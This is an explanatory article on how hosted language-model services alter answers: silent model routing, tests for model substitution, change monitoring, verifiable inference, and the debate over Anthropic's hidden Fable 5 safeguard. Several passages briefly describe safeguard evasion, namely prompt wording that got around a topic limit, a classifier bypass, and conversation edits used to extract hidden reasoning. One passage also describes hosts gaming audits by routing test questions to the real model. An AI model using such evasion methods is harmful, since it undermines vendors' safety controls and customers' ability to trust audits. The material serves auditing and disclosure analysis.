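| Remove the system prompt | On the API, run the request with and without it | The instructions |
| Read the response record | Check the model name, stop reason and token counts | Routing, a length limit, a classifier or less reasoning |

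Each comparison also needs repeats, because one try on each side means very little. If a prompt works nine times out of ten in one set-up and three times out of ten in the other, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. Alternating between the two set-ups within the same hour also helps, because both then get similar traffic and batch effects.

Reading the response record takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it on every run. A sample record in Cloudflare's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists 34 input tokens, 182 output tokens and a top-p of 0.98. Reasoning used 32 of the output tokens, leaving 150 for the visible answer. If the same request later used no reasoning tokens, the first things to check would be the effort setting and the model. If its input count rose to 300, somebody had probably added text to the prompt.

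### A complaint about GPT-5.6 Pro

In July 2026, ChatGPT subscribers began complaining on OpenAI's forum that GPT-5.6 Pro, the most expensive option in the menu, answered almost instantly and badly. The thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* includes several of their experiments, which together cover much of the procedure for finding out which layer changed.

One subscriber sent the same difficult prompt in five new chats, at Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, and had the answers ranked before revealing the labels. Pro came last. Hiding the labels was a good precaution, but there was only one answer per level. If all five levels were equally good, Pro would come last one time in five by chance, and the chance of it coming last on three separate prompts would be 1 in 125.

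The other checks are more informative. The fault appeared in two browsers and on a phone, and it continued after the user cleared cookies, so the user's own software probably wasn't the cause. Extra High still reasoned normally, which makes a general outage less likely. Another subscriber borrowed a friend's account and used Pro on the same device for five days without trouble, which suggests the cause was something OpenAI had attached to the subscriber's own account.

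The response records fit this explanation. They listed the selected model as "gpt-5-6-pro", but the "resolved_model_slug" field contained "gpt-5-5-mini". In a second thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user requested GPT-5.6 Thinking with extended effort on 23 August and logged the request's ID and exact time. The record again listed the mini model. Three days later, the mismatch disappeared within a few hours.

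OpenAI eventually replied that it may temporarily limit access to some models "based on account activity", even for paying customers, and declined to give details. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists failed logins and access from unknown locations among the reasons for a "temporary downgrade". An account check therefore most likely changed the routing. This may not explain every case, because OpenAI also deployed a fix that helped only some users, and one person had the same trouble on a new account.

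### What a model name in the metadata can prove

If the logs are genuine, they prove that OpenAI's servers returned two different model names for the same request. Users couldn't have established that from an impression of poor quality. Several people on different accounts found the same pair of names, so a fault in one person's browser can't explain the mismatch.

The logs aren't proof that GPT-5.5 mini wrote the answers. Subscribers asked OpenAI what the field meant, but OpenAI didn't explain it in its closing post. The near-instant replies make a smaller model likely, but a Pro model running with very little reasoning could also have produced them. An outsider also can't tell from the threads how many customers were affected, because people with the problem went looking for those threads.

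An earlier case shows that labels can mislead. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user called LyraHalewick exported their data and found GPT-5.4 named on every message, although they had selected GPT-5.5. Another user then noticed that the Android app labelled a message 5.5 while the browser labelled the same message 5.4, so at least one label was wrong. Both users later saw 5.5 again without an explanation, so the cause could have been rerouting or a display error. A documented field is better evidence. For example, when OpenAI rerouted Codex requests, it named the responding model in a log entry.

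Asking the model what it is works less well than reading any of these labels. The second user asked at least 20 times and always got the name of the selected model, whatever the label said. The model may have repeated a name from its hidden prompt. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, another user suspected a substitution because GPT-5.5 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024, when the official date was December 2025. Someone replied that models describe themselves poorly.

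In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify themselves. The models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5 percent of direct questions about size or quantization got a reliable answer. When a system prompt told other companies' models that they were Llama, the test misidentified them most of the time.

### Comparing a service with the original weights

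With an open-weight model, an auditor can compare a host's answers with answers from the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only text. In its main form, the auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources and counts how often pairs of answers have the same character in the same position. The test then calculates

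distance = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two host answers match at 14, and a reference answer and a host answer match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10), or 6. If both sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to 0. To test whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least that large.

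In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4 percent. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this and the code is public.

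A failed test doesn't show which layer changed. Perplexity's answers were unusually similar to one another, which could come from a lower effective temperature with the weights unchanged. The distance was also only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming tasks.

### When a host substitutes only some answers

Cai and colleagues looked for ways around such tests. When a host answered only 20 percent of requests with an 8-bit copy, the test by Gao and colleagues flagged the host about as often as it would by chance. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from the originals were right about half the time. Benchmark scores were too close to tell the two apart, and a dishonest host could recognize well-known test questions and send those to the real model. Greedy decoding also failed as a check, because none of the hosted answers to 100 queries exactly matched the ones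 the researchers generated locally.

Honest hosts cause trouble for these tests as well, since they use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the host:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

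The method first finds the single temperature that brings the average z closest to zero, which corrects for differences that affect every answer. It then counts the answers with a z above 3. A host that quietly uses another model for one request in ten should produce a few such answers, while a host with an unusual temperature should not.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. With 200 requests, the method detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 tests. Even with 400 requests, it never detected 10 percent substitution when the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served by its own developer. A host that swaps in a model's previous version is therefore still difficult to catch.

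Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits and strings instead. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. If the real model gives a suspicious string 2 percent of the time, a known substitute does so 62 percent of the time, and the host does so 20 percent of the time, the substitute's share of the traffic is

(20 − 2) / (62 − 2) = 30 percent

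When the two models in a pair behaved differently enough, the method detected 30 percent substitution 85 percent of the time, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same model, which the researchers attributed to differences in quantization and kernels. A test this sensitive finds real differences, but many may not matter to a customer.

### Watching one service over time

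*From Models to Services* (2026) points out that an auditor can only compare a closed model with its own past, because nobody outside the vendor has the weights. The most sensitive method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its next token. If "clear" has a probability of 0.67, its log probability is −0.40. If the probability slips to 0.65, the log probability becomes −0.43, even though the text would look the same.

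Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the log probabilities of the first token. These values fluctuate slightly from run to run, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. On the live services, it found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details when asked.

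The method can't normally distinguish new weights from new server software. In one exception, on the host Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text. Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter supplied log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), describes a test that needs only the model's text output. The test uses prompts for which the top two tokens are nearly tied, so that repeated requests at temperature zero give different first words. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending each endpoint five such prompts three times a day, and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's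 public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

A vendor could offer stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the machine that its operator can't secretly alter. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the software and weights inside, and the customer compares it with a published one. When Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B and 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by less than 3 percent and the first word took 16 percent longer. The customer still has to trust the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the approach depends on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

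A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a calculation without repeating it or seeing the weights. Full proofs are slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B. The paper proposes a faster scheme that records a fingerprint of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds but rests on weaker assumptions. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method adds 0.97 percent to the provider's running time for LLaMA2.

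Song's design covers more of the serving stack. The vendor commits in advance to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and a program later checks random pieces of the calculation. If half the pieces were wrong, 20 random checks would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing them all. The scheme uses far more than 20 checks because a dishonest vendor could keep retrying until it passed.

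Its default guarantee would still let a vendor skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10 percent means the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work, and a proof for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, took 450 seconds on a GPU. Safety classifiers would need a separate commitment. All of these methods also depend on the vendor's cooperation, so for now a customer who wants to check a closed model is mostly limited to statistics.

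### What a study of model behaviour should record

A study should keep enough information for someone else to work out which system produced its results:

- the product, the host and any reseller, with the date and time of each request
- the exact model name requested and the one returned
- the effort, decoding settings and output limit, including any left at their defaults
- the full system prompt, tool descriptions and other added text
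- the number of runs per task, the raw answers, stop reasons and token counts
- how the scoring treated errors, blocked requests and answers from a fallback model

Failing to name the host can be a serious mistake. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 academic papers that had used unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They tested three resellers and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37 percent through the resellers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Such a check can't prove which model was running, but readers of those papers have little reason to assume it was the one named.

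Results from an official API may not hold for the app either. The app adds its own prompt, memory and filters, and it may run a different version under the same name, as ChatGPT and Codex did with GPT‑5.6 Sol in August 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report on the August update, the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and without system-level safeguards but tested capabilities at maximum effort, so no single ChatGPT setting corresponds to both sets of results.

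In that report's sexual content test, GPT‑5.6 Sol avoided prohibited content in 91.4 percent of deliberately difficult cases, down from 97.0 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI applies an extra filter for this content in ChatGPT, so app users may never see the decline. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 to 90.1 percent, yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. Either the filters or the difficulty of the simulated conversations could explain that difference. A tester would have to run the same conversations in the app to find out.

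## Should users be told when the stack alters an answer?

Every hosted answer depends on the serving stack, and telling users about each change in batch size would help nobody. The dispute is about changes a vendor makes on purpose, expecting them to make the user's answer worse. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safeguard of this kind and decided not to tell users when it affected them.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

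Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quotes its passage on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building pipelines for a model's first stage of training, building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answered and the app told the user. For requests about frontier LLM development, Fable itself would answer less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

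*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's reasons. The company feared that Fable would speed up other developers who might lack matching safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also work against people willing to break them.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. This could be a large share of those organizations' requests. If every organization sent the same number of requests, the share would be at least 30 percent. The affected organizations probably send more than average, which would lower it.

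Researchers and developers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". On 10 June, Anthropic apologized and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason. It revised the system card the next day.

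### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples. The simplest is prompt modification, in which the service adds or changes text before the model reads it. For example, it could add an instruction to give only a general, textbook-level reply, which would work like any other hidden prompt.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that the engine adds to the model's internal activity while it runs:

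h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is the vector and α sets its strength. One way to find v is to take the model's average activity on superficial answers and subtract its average activity on detailed ones. Adding v pushes the model towards superficial answers.

Suppose that in the sky example, the activity just before the output is (2, 1). The first number is the score for "clear" and the second is the score for "blue", while "grey" stays at 0. Adding the vector (−1, 1) gives (1, 2), which makes "blue" the most likely word at 67 percent and lowers "clear" to 24 percent. A real model has thousands of such numbers, and a vector usually represents a broad trait instead of one word.

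The third method is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. In a common version called LoRA, the engine replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. With B and A each 8 numbers wide on their short side, they contain 160,000 between them, or 0.16 percent as many. An engine can apply the extra weights to flagged requests and leave them out for everyone else.

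Weakening a model on one subject without damaging its other work seems difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made Claude's reasoning fail repeatedly.

### Is it still the same model?

If two services are the same model when they run the same weights, modifying the prompt doesn't change the model, but adding weights does. The added weights come from training and take part in the calculation just as the original weights do. A vendor could even add BA to the original weights W once and save the result as a new file.

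Steering is harder to classify because the file of weights stays the same. But many layers calculate Wx + b, where x is the input and b is a list of fixed numbers that belongs to the weights. Adding αv to the result gives

Wx + (b + αv)

so the engine gets the same result as it would if somebody had edited b. It makes more sense to treat a steered model as a different model too, since a benchmark score for the unsteered one no longer describes it. Anthropic's assurance that each model name refers to one fixed set of weights doesn't settle the question. The company could keep that promise to the letter and still add other numbers while the model runs.

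Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. A service that monitors a model by sending it the letter "x" every hour would not trigger a safeguard about AI development. Comparing the model with Mythos 5, which has the same weights, would have revealed more, but only vetted organizations could use Mythos 5.

### The argument for a hidden safeguard

Anthropic's apology, quoted by Willison (2026), includes its reasons for the original choice. With the unstated first step added, the argument runs:

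1. A vendor can have good reasons to withhold some kinds of help.
2. A visible safeguard can be probed, because each notice tells an attacker which wording failed.
3. A safeguard that has to withstand probing takes longer to build and must cover more ground, so it catches more harmless requests.
4. A hidden safeguard therefore does less harm to innocent users, and the vendor can release the model sooner.

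Many critics rejected the first step in this case, and their objections apply to a visible limit as well.

The second step is sound. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls a visible downgrade an "oracle" for attackers and quotes a user who said Fable would help with his research if he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". The user may have been joking. The cybersecurity classifier, which was visible from the start, provides better evidence that people get around such safeguards. Researchers found a way past it in June, which led to US export controls on the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's replacement blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming.

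Hiding a safeguard is more effective for some subjects than others. An attacker who asks for an exploit can run it to see whether it works. Advice about training a large model is much harder to check, so a hidden limit is more likely to fool both a rival developer and an innocent user.

Events since June only partly support the third step. Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives, but it has published no count of them for AI development from before or after the change. By September, it listed AI development among the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates. The increase may have been temporary, or the rate may be low only compared with that of cybersecurity, where Anthropic's safeguards are broader.

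The visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity had also become much more precise by September, which shows that a vendor can narrow a safeguard without hiding it. But the biology safeguards had a lot of room to improve, because Anthropic deliberately made them very broad at launch.

Visibility may even have helped Anthropic find mistaken flags, because after the reversal it asked users to report them through feedback buttons and an appeal form. Users couldn't appeal against the hidden safeguard because they couldn't see it, so the company's claim that it had "very few false positives" rested entirely on its own judgement of which requests were harmless.

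Whether a hidden safeguard does less harm than a visible one depends partly on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the hidden one weakens the answers to 300 harmless requests in a million, and the visible one sends 3,000 to Opus and labels the answers. The hidden one does less harm only if a secretly weakened answer is less than ten times as bad as a labelled answer from Opus. That could be true for a casual question, but for someone about to spend $50,000 on a training run, bad advice that looks like Fable's best work could easily be a hundred times worse.

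Providers can discourage probing in other ways, such as charging for blocked requests, which Anthropic now does for AI development. Some safeguards don't depend on secrecy. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, because people had used such edits to extract that thinking. Anthropic explained the change publicly, and knowing about it doesn't help anyone get around it.

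### The arguments against

A user can't correct for a weakness they don't know about. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, gives the example of his own travel app, for which he had trained some of the search and ranking models himself, work that only AI laboratories used to do. If Claude gave him bad advice about them, he could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or a hidden policy had taken effect. A user who is notified can try another company's model.

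Ready's app was probably never a target, since Anthropic aimed the safeguard at frontier models. But his argument depends only on the possibility that it was, which he had no way to rule out. thezvi similarly argues that even if the safeguard affects 0.03 percent of requests, people may worry about it in 3 percent of theirs, which would be worse than a clear downgrade in 0.3 percent. The 3 percent is his guess, but the reaction in June fits his account. Many people on Twitter insisted that the true rate was far above 0.03 percent, and without notices, users could neither confirm nor disprove this.

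Hidden safeguards also make tests unreliable. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. Anthropic could explain that safeguards had interrupted 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts and that Opus 4.8 had finished them. If those safeguards had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only a slightly weaker model. The problem would have been worse in AI research, because governments and safety researchers want to know how much models can speed up AI development, and an outside test could have underestimated this for Fable 5.

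A third objection is that a vendor can use hidden limits against its rivals. Anthropic competes with some of the developers it was restricting, and it kept using its best model for its own research. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, argued that this arrangement would increase the imbalance of power while the frontier still advanced. Lambert called the safeguard a market entrenchment tactic.

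Anthropic answered that its ban on building competing models is standard in the industry. It also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to get more out of their own chips, in a statement reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its later rules are consistent with that reason, since the examples on its current help page include code for "certain non-standard chips", which the June list did not. But a limit can serve both security and commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell from the rules which mattered more.

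Making the safeguard visible answered only part of this objection, because a rival now knows when Fable has declined to help but still doesn't get the help. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, compares the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to build competitors to its programs on Windows. Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals. Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but said the change did not fully restore trust.

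thezvi, who thought the hidden safeguard was a serious mistake, also raises a point in Anthropic's defence. Every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects, and users rarely learn exactly which answers this has weakened. That is true, but a habit from training is in the weights, so it affects testers and customers alike and an ordinary evaluation can measure it. A safeguard that switches on for selected requests can leave the published scores intact and weaken only the answers that matter to a particular customer.

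The arguments for telling users are stronger, at least when a vendor deliberately lowers the quality of an answer. A notice can still leave out the classifier's score and its detailed rules.

### What vendors disclose now

Anthropic had not kept the policy itself secret. Anyone who read far enough into the system card could learn that it existed, but nobody could find out whether it had affected a particular answer. Vendors now offer several kinds of disclosure, each with its own gaps:

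| Form | Who offers it | What a user still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | OpenAI in its Model Spec, Anthropic in its system cards | Whether the policy affected this answer |
| Published system prompt | Anthropic for its apps, xAI for Grok | Unpublished versions and text added by other software |
| Label on the answer | Anthropic's apps after a fallback | Changes that don't involve another model |
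| Machine-readable reason | Anthropic's API for classifier blocks, OpenAI's API for cybersecurity blocks | The exact rule or score |
| Change log | OpenAI for ChatGPT and its API, Anthropic for its apps and their prompts | Most changes to servers and engines |
| Incident report | Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai | Faults that the vendor missed or chose not to report |

A label is the most useful of these to someone reading an answer, because they see it in time to act on it. A program needs the machine-readable reason, and a researcher needs that and the change log. An incident report has the most detail but usually appears after the damage is done. For example, Anthropic published its account of its 2025 faults more than a month after the first one began.

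OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.6 Pro subscribers in 2026 resembles the first version of Anthropic's safeguard in that subscribers had to discover the probable downgrade for themselves. A label such as "answered by a smaller model" would have saved them weeks of experiments. It would also have warned a few people who were abusing their accounts, which may be why OpenAI declined to give details.

Some deliberate alterations don't need a label on each answer. Anthropic adds an invisible watermark to text from models released after 2 August 2026, so the serving stack affects the wording of ordinary replies. The company announced the watermark and says it has no practical effect on quality. If that is right, disclosing it in a general policy is enough. Outsiders have limited means of checking, since the detection tool is for now open only to eligible organizations, such as regulators, news media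 and independent researchers.

### What the law requires

The watermark is there because the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form. Anthropic signed the related code of practice on transparency in July 2026. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Both duties apply to the deployed system as well as the model behind it. Neither requires the provider to name the model that answered or to disclose that a safeguard has weakened the answer.

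The Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to give developers who build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Under a separate code of practice for these models, published in 2025, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on their most powerful models that includes the system prompt and the topics the model is meant to refuse. That would let a regulator examine part of the serving stack, but the code doesn't entitle users to see the full report.

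The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are stricter. Providers will have to tell organizations that use such a system about its accuracy, limitations and any changes planned in advance. These rules don't apply yet, and they wouldn't normally cover a chat app or coding assistant.

US federal guidance is unusual in mentioning the system prompt, but it covers only what the government buys. A July 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy language models whose developers have not intentionally built in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. A limit on help with chip design isn't obviously a partisan judgement, so the order's main rule probably wouldn't cover it. The Office of Management and Budget's December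 2025 guidance tells agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, material for users and a way to send feedback, but it doesn't require a notice on each answer.

Since January 2026, California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A sentence in a long system card may well satisfy this requirement. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must report certain safety incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer, but no incident category covers a developer that misleads its users about the quality of an answer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe risks and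 incidents.

None of these laws clearly requires a vendor to tell a user that a router chose a cheaper model, that a classifier became stricter or that the engine steered an answer. General consumer law may cover some of these cases. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital services, a company can change a service beyond what is needed to meet the contract only if the contract gives a valid reason for the change and the company clearly informs the consumer. But the directive protects consumers, and most of the people targeted by Fable's hidden safeguard would have been using Fable for work.
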